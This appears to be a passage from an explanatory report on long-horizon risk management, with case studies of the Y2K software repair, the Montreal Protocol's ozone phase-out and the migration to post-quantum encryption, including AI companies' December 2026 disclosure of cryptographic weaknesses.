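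Quiggin also points to the lack of serious incidents in 1999, although Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000, as programs began to handle later dates. After that quiet year, the sceptics predicted that little would happen even in schools, small firms and countries that had hardly prepared. Others expected widespread failures among small businesses, and governments warned travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, but the sceptics' forecast proved more accurate.

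In January 2000, IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, according to Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*. Of this, $40–50 billion went on unnecessary repairs, about $20 billion on excessive contingency planning and $6.5 billion on extra staff over the New Year. The overspending was between a fifth and a quarter of the $320 billion that IDC thought the world had spent, so even by this critical estimate, most of the money was well spent. Kappelman similarly guesses that 80–90% of it went where it should have. IDC made its estimate with the benefit of hindsight, after the date had passed quietly.

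Fixing on failure works less well for date faults than for everyday bugs, because many date faults would have appeared at once. If a company's programmers can repair five faults a day and 500 appear on the first working day of January, the last one waits 100 days, and the company cannot easily hire help when every other company needs it too. In reply to Quiggin, a software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems raised a similar problem for laboratories, where blood samples perish, some tests are urgent, and a stoppage of a few days also creates a backlog.

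Quiggin replied that such cases confirmed his view that the repair was a success for large organisations with systems that depended on dates and a waste for a small shop. He and his critics agree about satellite navigation and microwave ovens, but disagree about the many systems in between, such as software that calculates capital gains tax. Quiggin thinks errors in such systems are routine and cheap to correct afterwards. One of his critics expected the corrections and lawsuits to cost far more than the repair.

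### The countries that did little

Countries that started repairs late came nowhere near the collapse that some forecasters had predicted. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". In Italy, courthouse computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court system in Bari erased its 1999 data. In Russia, a telephone switch failed in one region, and a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the far east without heat. The committee could not confirm that the date change caused every incident it listed.

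One explanation is that these countries had less to repair, as Koskinen said of developing countries in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Accounts kept on paper, for example, did not depend on software that could misread the date. But Italy was a rich industrial country, so this can explain only part of its experience.

Late starters also benefited from work that others had paid for. When a software company repairs a widely used program, customers anywhere can get the repair by installing the new version. Multinational companies also helped their suppliers. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* reports that, according to Motorola, the company's $225 million Y2K budget included helping Asian suppliers find faults and paying overtime to staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year.

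The work had also become much cheaper. In 1996, a repair cost an estimated $1–2 per line of code on large business computers. Automated tools later cut this to a few cents, although experts had expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998. At those rates, the cost of repairing a 300,000-line program fell from at least $300,000 to perhaps $10,000. Late starters could also skip equipment that others had already tested and found safe. They benefited from waiting only because others had started earlier. If every country had waited until 1999, there would have been fewer good tools and no test results to use. The Cooperation Center noted that the early starters were the countries most dependent on computers, which could not risk waiting.

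The center's own spending figures do not settle the matter. Its index of Y2K spending in 50 countries ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a 159-fold difference. The center attributes the gap partly to Sweden's greater dependence on computers. But the index already adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, which leaves a large gap to be explained by other causes. Cheaper late repairs and hidden costs probably explain some of it. Bulgaria may also have repaired much less.

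The reported outcomes are no more reliable than the spending figures. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate Special Committee, said people abroad were embarrassed about their problems and did not talk about them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Many organisations also had extra staff ready or switched to manual work, so a system could fail without customers noticing.

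The comparison shows that a country could start late, spend little and avoid disaster while others did the expensive early work. It also shows that officials knew too little about other countries' computers to predict what would happen there. It cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because no country was cut off from everyone else's repairs. It also does not show that the United States could have spent as little as Italy. Some analysts found that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States, so American spending was not unusual among countries that relied heavily on computers.

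### Better comparisons

Comparing users of the same software is more informative than comparing countries, because the users differ less. Some American shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers more than once for the same purchase. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 senders. Officials traced most of these claims to doctors, hospitals and other providers that had not upgraded, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings whose managers had not installed the manufacturer's upgrade.

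These cases show that the fault was real and that the repairs worked. They also partly support Quiggin, since the failures were mostly minor and people fixed them quickly. But owners had generally repaired the most important systems first, so those still unrepaired in January 2000 were not a fair sample. A duplicate card charge is weak evidence of what would have happened with an unrepaired air traffic or pension system.

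Tests on those important systems would be the best evidence. An executive at Bell Atlantic, a telephone company that spent close to $400 million, told Nextgov (1999) that its tests had found serious faults. A manager at an insurance company told Computerworld that its code would have failed without repair. Both had large budgets to justify, and nobody collected test records from many companies to see how often serious faults turned up. Bennett's committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it relied on what witnesses and researchers had expected in 1998 and early 1999. Almost ten years later, Slate found that no government or academic body had looked into the question since. The records that could have kept Y2K from the prevention paradox were scattered among thousands of companies that had no reason to publish them.

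### After the deadline

Most of the institutions closed within weeks. The Senate Special Committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. Software with a full four-digit year needed little upkeep. However, organisations that had set back their clocks still had to make a permanent repair, and windowed programs would need attention before their pivot years.

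GAO wanted to keep the kind of leadership that the President's Council had provided. In September 2000, it suggested that Congress consider creating a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, who could apply the same approach to computer security. OMB objected to a new office and doubted that the approach would transfer. It argued that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, and much simpler than security, where the threat keeps changing. GAO accepted that Y2K was unusual but answered that security needed a full-time leader just as much. Replacing breakable encryption is a similarly vast software repair, but there is no known date by which it must be finished, so it tests whether the Y2K approach can work without a fixed deadline.

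## Rules that tightened as substitutes appeared: protecting the ozone layer

Owners of faulty software in the 1990s knew the day on which it would fail and could test a repair on a copy. Governments trying to protect the ozone layer had no known date of failure, could not test a remedy before applying it, and had no ready replacement for many uses of the chemicals responsible. They made poor use of the first eleven years of warning. In 1987 they agreed on a treaty that was too weak for the problem, then tightened it repeatedly as companies found substitutes.

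### Why delay was costly

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean circuit boards.

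Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so air currents eventually carry them into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react with ozone again. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

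Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and thin clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns in spring.

CFCs also last a long time. CFC-12, once the standard coolant in refrigerators and cars, survives for about a century on average, and CFC-11, used mainly in foam, for about 50 years. The amount in the air therefore behaves like water in a bath with a very small drain:

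*Yearly change in stock = emissions − stock ÷ lifetime*

In the mid-1980s, the air held roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12, and factories and leaking equipment added about 400,000 tonnes a year. Natural processes removed about 1% of the stock, or 80,000 tonnes, each year. Halving emissions would have left the stock growing by about 120,000 tonnes a year, and stopping the growth would have taken a cut of about 80%. Even if all emissions had ended at once, about 61% of the gas would still have been in the air 50 years later. Working harder later could not make up for a late start, although it largely did in the year 2000 computer repair.

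### 1974 to 1985: an easy first step, then a stall

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. They had worked out the chemistry, but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. American shoppers began to avoid spray cans, and some manufacturers dropped CFCs before any law required it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted their own bans. The European Community, home to several large producers, agreed only to a 30% cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity.

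CFCs were easiest to give up in spray cans, where other propellants and simple pumps worked at little or no extra cost. They were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics, where their use kept growing. By 1987 world production of the two main CFCs had climbed back to roughly its 1974 level.

Even so, the response to the warning had some effect. Production had been growing by around 10% a year before 1974. If it had grown by only 3% a year after that, output in 1987 would have been almost 50% higher than it actually was. The bans caused only part of that difference, because shoppers' choices and weak economies also held production down.

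Work on the harder uses stopped, which was the larger failure. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested limiting all CFC production. Producers and their customers formed an alliance to oppose the limit, and the agency dropped the idea under the next administration. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s but largely gave up at about the same time.

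The danger also seemed to be shrinking. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone if emissions continued. Its estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The estimates changed because chemists kept correcting the reaction speeds in their models. None of the models included the reactions on polar clouds, so the estimates were falling while the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing.

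### What changed after 1985

In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure. Two months earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

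The hole drew attention to the problem, but scientists still disagreed about what had caused it, and some blamed changes in the winds. In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, was high. Their results came too late for the negotiators in Montreal, who concluded the protocol on 16 September 1987, so governments agreed to the first cuts before they had proof that CFCs had caused the hole.

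By then the main producers had already changed their position. In 1986 DuPont and the industry alliance said that they could support international limits. DuPont also said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation or prices gave it a reason to make them. The leading candidates were expected to cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. A company deciding whether to develop one faced a calculation of this kind:

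*Expected gain = chance of strict limits × profit if limits come − cost of research and factories*

Suppose a substitute would cost $150 million to develop and would earn $500 million under strict limits but nothing without them. If managers think there is a 10% chance of strict limits, they expect to lose $100 million. If they think the chance is 60%, they expect to gain $150 million, even though the chemistry is the same. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is consistent with what DuPont did. It stopped its research when American regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely.

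DuPont also had a reason to prefer a treaty to a national law, because a law would have restricted only American producers and left the market to their European rivals. The company's behaviour in early 1988 does not fit a settled plan to profit from substitutes, though some writers conclude that it backed the protocol because it expected such profits. In early March, its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, a NASA-organised panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes, and within days DuPont promised to end production.

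### How the protocol worked

The 1987 cuts were too small. Even if CFC use had halved by 1998, the amount in the air would have kept rising, because CFCs would still have entered it faster than they broke down. But the negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten.

| Meeting | CFC limit for richer countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, half that level by 1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 1992 |
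| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Halon phase-out by 2000, fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Halon phase-out by 1994, first binding limits on HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Gradual cuts in HFCs |

The cuts came in stages, and each applied to a weighted total instead of to single gases:

*Controlled total = sum of (tonnes of each gas × its ozone-depleting potential)*

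CFC-11 has an ozone-depletion potential of 1 by definition, and the solvent CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8. If its electronics firms found another way to clean circuit boards, a country could cut CFC-113 deeply and keep using CFC-12 in refrigerators for a few more years. The limits covered both production and consumption, and the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

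The protocol requires governments to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from scientific and technical panels. The technical panel included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which replacements worked in practice. In 1989 the panel reported that a full phase-out by 2000 was feasible, and governments adopted that date the following year. The panels still advise governments, and at a meeting in July 2026 they advised delegates on funding, inhalers and the halon still used in aircraft, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

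Governments can act on such advice quickly through an "adjustment", which tightens the schedule for a gas already on the list. They try to agree by consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries. The change binds every member about six months later, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

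Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, could not sell to them either. Members also restricted imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member made the market outside the treaty smaller. The rules also discouraged companies from moving their factories to countries with no limits.

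Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, but China and India stayed out at first because they expected to pay for a problem that others had caused. The Multilateral Fund, agreed on in London, covers the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if both countries joined, which they had done by 1992. In November 2026, governments gave the fund $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The technical panel had estimated that $1.2–1.7 billion was needed, the Ozone Secretariat (2026) reported in July.

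Exemptions kept a few hard-to-replace uses from delaying the phase-out of the others. A government could ask to keep a use after the phase-out if it had no feasible alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for society. The technical panel examined each request. Asthma inhalers were the main exempted use, and their manufacturers had years to develop and test other propellants while makers of refrigerators and foam switched to substitutes.

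### What the treaty achieved

Countries used about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1980s and reported using almost none after 2010. By the Ozone Secretariat's count, countries have now phased out 99.5% of all ozone-depleting substances. Since about 2000, the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

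The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of progress, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026, an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA quotes an estimate that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak.

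The 2022 assessment projected that, under policies then in force, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next edition may revise those dates. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the year when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere are projected to fall back to their pre-1980 level slipped from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 one. Part of the 17-year change reflects better estimates of how long the gases last. The rest comes from emissions that scientists had not expected in 2006, including leaks from old equipment.

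In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues modelled the atmosphere without the protocol, assuming that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. These figures overstate what the protocol achieved, because governments would very probably have acted at some point in those 80 years. The more realistic alternative is a treaty signed some years later, after more CFCs had built up in the air.

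### Cheating, leaks and upkeep

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, another group used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from a campaign group had found foam makers there using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

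Chinese authorities inspected factories and seized illegal CFC-11. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to the level before the rise. The treaty's reporting system had missed the cheating. Scientists caught it because they were measuring the air independently and two stations happened to be downwind. They never found the source of the rest of the increase.

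Another leak is legal, because the protocol does not limit ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace this exemption to an assumption that only about 0.5% of production would escape. They project that 3.6% will escape for the rest of the century if nothing changes. That would delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven), to around 2073 according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*. Governments put off a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

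The monitoring that exposed both problems is getting less upkeep. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026, governments discussed new stations in regions with few, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries. A factory that started making CFC-11 in such a region today might escape notice for longer than the ones in Shandong did.

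### Was it simply an easy problem?

A common explanation for this success is that the ozone problem was easy to solve. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the chemicals brought DuPont only about 2% of its revenue. The United States also had enough to gain from the protocol to sign it out of self-interest. In 1988 the EPA estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. The agency expected benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone.

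Most of this was also true in 1980, when the same few companies made the same chemicals and governments did almost nothing about uses other than spray cans. The small number of producers made an agreement possible, but new evidence of harm and the growing expectation of regulation better explain why it came in 1987 and not seven years earlier.

The claim that cheap substitutes were already available is even weaker. In 1987 chemists knew which molecules might work. HCFC-22, which does about a twentieth as much damage to the ozone layer as CFC-11, was already common in air conditioners. HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, looked like the best replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars. But no factory made it on a commercial scale, and companies had not finished testing its long-term toxicity, which takes years. It also did not mix with the lubricating oil in existing compressors, so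 engineers had to find new oils and redesign parts. The first large plants opened at the end of 1990, and carmakers switched to HFC-134a over the next few years.

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2021) compared patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes with those about molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, patents on substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500%. Dugoua concludes that the regime the protocol established triggered almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes.

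Her comparison controls for trends that affected chemical research in general. It separates the treaty's effect less well from that of the news about the ozone layer, which broke in the same few years and concerned only one of the two groups. Some of the increase probably came from the Antarctic findings and the fear of national laws. Patents also measure effort better than success, and a company may patent an old idea only when a market for it appears. That would still support her main point, since the idea was of little use to anyone until a company had a reason to develop it.

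Dugoua (2025) argues that innovation is missing from a standard prediction of game theory, that countries sign environmental treaties only when the cost to them is low. A modest first limit creates a market for substitutes, companies make them cheaper, and governments can then set a stricter limit. Costs were low by the time of the deepest cuts partly because earlier cuts had encouraged companies to develop substitutes. Electronics firms, for example, had regarded CFC-113 as hard to replace, but within a few years many were cleaning circuit boards with water or had changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

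Substitution worked better in some cases than in others. Airlines still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires, more than 30 years after richer countries stopped making it for that purpose, because no effective alternative has replaced it. HFCs replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so they needed replacing too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

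## A repair with no fixed deadline: replacing breakable encryption

Unlike the Y2K repair, replacing breakable encryption has no known deadline, and spies can use the warning time too. Since 1994, cryptographers have known that a large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic. Such a machine would compute with the quantum states of particles and solve a few kinds of problem far faster than an ordinary computer. Standard replacements took thirty years to produce. Large web companies have since switched quickly, and most other organisations slowly. In December 2026, AI companies disclosed weaknesses that may leave the slower organisations much less time than they had planned for.

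### What a quantum computer would break

Two computers that have never met must agree on a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages, often over a line that others can tap. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. In one common method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides openly agree on two numbers, say 23 and 5. The first computer picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The second picks 15 and sends 19, the remainder for 5 to the 15th power. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power and again keeps the remainder:

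*19⁶ ÷ 23 leaves a remainder of 2*

*8¹⁵ ÷ 23 leaves a remainder of 2*

Both sides now have the key, 2, and neither has sent it. An eavesdropper who saw 23, 5, 8 and 19 still has to work out one of the secret powers. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography applies the same idea to points on a curve and works with shorter numbers. RSA, another common method, relies on how hard it is to split a huge number into its two prime factors.

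Public-key methods also produce digital signatures. A website's certificate carries a signature from a company that browsers trust, so a browser can check that it has reached the real site.

The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could defeat all of these methods by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has four steps. Raising 7 to half that number gives 7², or 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5. For a 600-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could do it. The ciphers that scramble the messages themselves, once both sides have a key, are in less danger. According to *Observability for Post-Quantum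 TLS Readiness* (2026), they need larger safety margins but do not break in the same way.

An eavesdropper can record the 8, the 19 and the encrypted messages today, store them, and recover the key years later, once a quantum computer exists. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Replacing the encryption later cannot protect traffic that has already been recorded, just as phasing out CFCs could not remove those already in the air.

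### Mosca's rule

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a rule for deciding when to start. The switch is already late if:

*Years the data must stay secret + years the switch takes > years until the break*

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption, which will be broken in 15 years. The last record it sends under the old encryption, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but an eavesdropper can read it in year 15. To be safe, the hospital would have to finish the replacement by year 5, three years earlier. Records it sends under the old encryption between years 5 and 8 can be read before their 10 years are up.

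If the break comes in year 8 instead, even an instant switch would be too late for records sent during the past two years, which would become readable before their ten years were up.

The first number is zero for a signature that only has to prove who is at the other end of a connection now, because nobody can impersonate a website in last year's conversation. If the break is 15 years away, the hospital could take 8 years to replace its signatures and still finish 7 years early. This is a good reason to replace key exchange first, as most organisations have done, but it holds only while the break is distant.

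Nobody knows when the encryption will be broken, so an official who wants to postpone replacing it can always assume a later year, and no one can prove that assumption wrong.

### Thirty years to a standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public contest for replacements in 2016, 22 years after Shor's result. It chose four methods in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, the main standard for key exchange, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

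Not all of those 22 years were wasted. ML-KEM grew out of research that began to appear in 2005, so a contest in the 1990s could not have chosen it. Rushing would also have been risky. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a method still under consideration in the contest, in about an hour on a single processor core. No test can prove that a method will withstand an attack nobody has thought of yet, so confidence comes from years of failed attempts to break it. Most organisations that have switched therefore use a hybrid of an old key exchange and ML-KEM, so that an attacker would have to break both.

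Governments then set target dates. Australia aims to finish the switch by 2030, and Britain and the United States by 2035, according to *Mind the Gap*, a survey of national policies by Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026). Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that a US executive order of June 2026 set earlier dates for the most important systems, 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures.

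Some companies chose earlier dates. Google announced in March 2026 that it would finish the replacement by 2029. In April, Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of websites, set the same 2029 target. It cited two new papers on how large a quantum computer must be to run Shor's method, according to *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026).

### Who has switched

In early 2024, about 2% of Cloudflare's connections over the newest version of TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, used a quantum-resistant key exchange, according to *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) put the share at over 65% of human traffic by April 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the share including bots was 57.3% in the third quarter, up from 32% a year earlier.

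These figures describe visits, so popular sites and up-to-date browsers dominate them. Wickramasinghe and colleagues counted websites instead. They tried to connect to a million popular domains three times between July 2025 and March 2026, and analysed the 684,494 that completed a modern TLS connection every time. In *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) contacted up to 10,000 individual servers for each of seven services.

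| What the researchers counted | Share with quantum-resistant protection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by people to sites on Cloudflare | over 65% | Cloudflare |
| Popular websites, key exchange | 49% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Government websites among them | 38% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Individual web servers | 9.1% | Haque and colleagues |
| Mail servers | 0.5–0.6% | Haque and colleagues |
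| Servers for remote control of computers (RDP) | 1 in 8,602 | Haque and colleagues |
| Popular websites, signatures | none | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |

The gap between the first row and the fourth arises partly because a visit to a website often involves two connections. The browser connects to a company such as Cloudflare, which then fetches the page from the site owner's server. Haque and colleagues quote Cloudflare's figure that only 7.4% of those servers support the new key exchange, so a visitor's data can be safe on the first connection but open to a future code-breaker on the second.

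Almost all the progress came from a few companies that run websites for others. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute 94% of the protected sites to such platforms, and nearly 70% to Cloudflare and Fastly alone. More than three-quarters of the sites on managed platforms had the new key exchange, compared with fewer than a tenth of those whose owners seemed to manage their own encryption. Cloudflare had begun preparing in 2019 and turned the protection on for all its customers in 2022, two years before the standards were final. Browser makers added support on their side through automatic updates, so most website owners did not have to make any decisions, find money or do any work.

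The change also added very little overhead. Across 328,290 sites, the median difference in connection time between the hybrid and the old method was zero milliseconds, and each side sent about one extra kilobyte.

Official deadlines had no visible effect. Countries with targets of 2030 or 2031 had protected 32% of the sites in the sample on average, and those with later targets 46%. The difference nearly disappears when Wickramasinghe and colleagues compare sites with the same type of hosting. Among sites that owners ran themselves, 9.6% were protected in countries with earlier targets and 8.4% in those with later ones. Among sites on Cloudflare, the shares were 93.5% and 94.1%. A deadline several years away may still speed up the work as it approaches, and outsiders cannot see an agency's plans or its internal networks. But the start has been slow in Canada, Germany and India, where fewer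 than 7% of government sites had switched by March 2026.

Adoption was already slowing. The share of protected sites rose by 16 percentage points between July and November 2025, but by less than two in the next four months. Once the large platforms had switched most of their customers, the remaining sites were mainly ones whose owners had to make the change themselves.

### Why certificates and older systems lag

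Many older systems need another upgrade first. The new key exchange works only with the latest version of TLS, which 43% of the servers that Haque and colleagues reached did not support. Private links between offices often run on specialised hardware, and Cloudflare says makers of such equipment took years to agree on a method that worked across brands. Owners have to replace devices that have too little memory or cannot receive updates.

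Certificates are harder still to replace, partly because the new signatures are much larger. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) lists a signature as 64 bytes with a common elliptic-curve method and 3,309 bytes with the new standard. A typical web connection carries four signatures, so the total grows from 256 bytes to 13,236. The companies that issue certificates must also create new keys, and every browser and device must be set up to trust them. No single company can make all these changes for its customers, the way Cloudflare could with key exchange.

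Even after a server adds the new signatures, an attacker who can forge the old ones may trick a visitor's computer into using them for as long as the server still accepts them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), owners therefore have to turn the old methods off, which cuts off any customer or supplier who has not upgraded, and then replace passwords and other secrets that may have leaked.

### The disclosures of December 2026

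On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the NSA, separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption at once. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the same networks had a deadline of 1 January, which was weeks away. The day after the announcement, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). NIST (2026) told organisations in general to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

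In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a patch to one program cannot remove them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also moved their own systems' switch to new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Two days earlier, Cloudflare (2026) had brought its date forward from 2029 to 2027.

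These weaknesses are unrelated to the papers Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the replacements. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks in those papers would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the galaxy has left. NIST remains confident in its new standards.

Officials have not named the affected methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, the most common kind, are broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Valsorda, an engineer who maintains a widely used cryptography library, bases this on the methods the NSA told operators to look for and on the absence of any news about quantum hardware. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA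 usually approves only one method of each type, so a method it leaves out may still be secure.

If Valsorda is right, the third number in Mosca's rule no longer depends on when someone builds a quantum computer. ML-KEM would still protect hybrid connections, although their older half is usually one of the suspect curves. Signatures would be the more urgent problem. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found that 43% of website certificates used elliptic-curve signatures and the other 57% used RSA. Organisations that left signatures until last because the break seemed distant would have made a reasonable choice based on a false assumption.

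The companies have probably gained some time by keeping their methods secret, but nobody can say how much. Anthropic warns that American companies are not the only ones doing such research, and a rival that found the same weaknesses would have no reason to announce it. The timing could have been worse, because ten years earlier there would have been no standard to switch to. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that there was no better moment for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing and installing replacements.

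Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a version of the Y2K repair without the years of planning and testing, in which rushed changes take down important systems. The British agency has kept its 2030 date for the highest-priority systems, while NIST plans to publish a stricter timetable soon. As of 5 December, it is too early to know how practical the attacks are, or whether the announcements will hurry anyone except the companies that had already begun the switch. An early sign of wider change will be the first quantum-resistant certificates on ordinary websites, especially websites whose owners manage their own encryption.

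## How money for outbreak preparedness rises and falls

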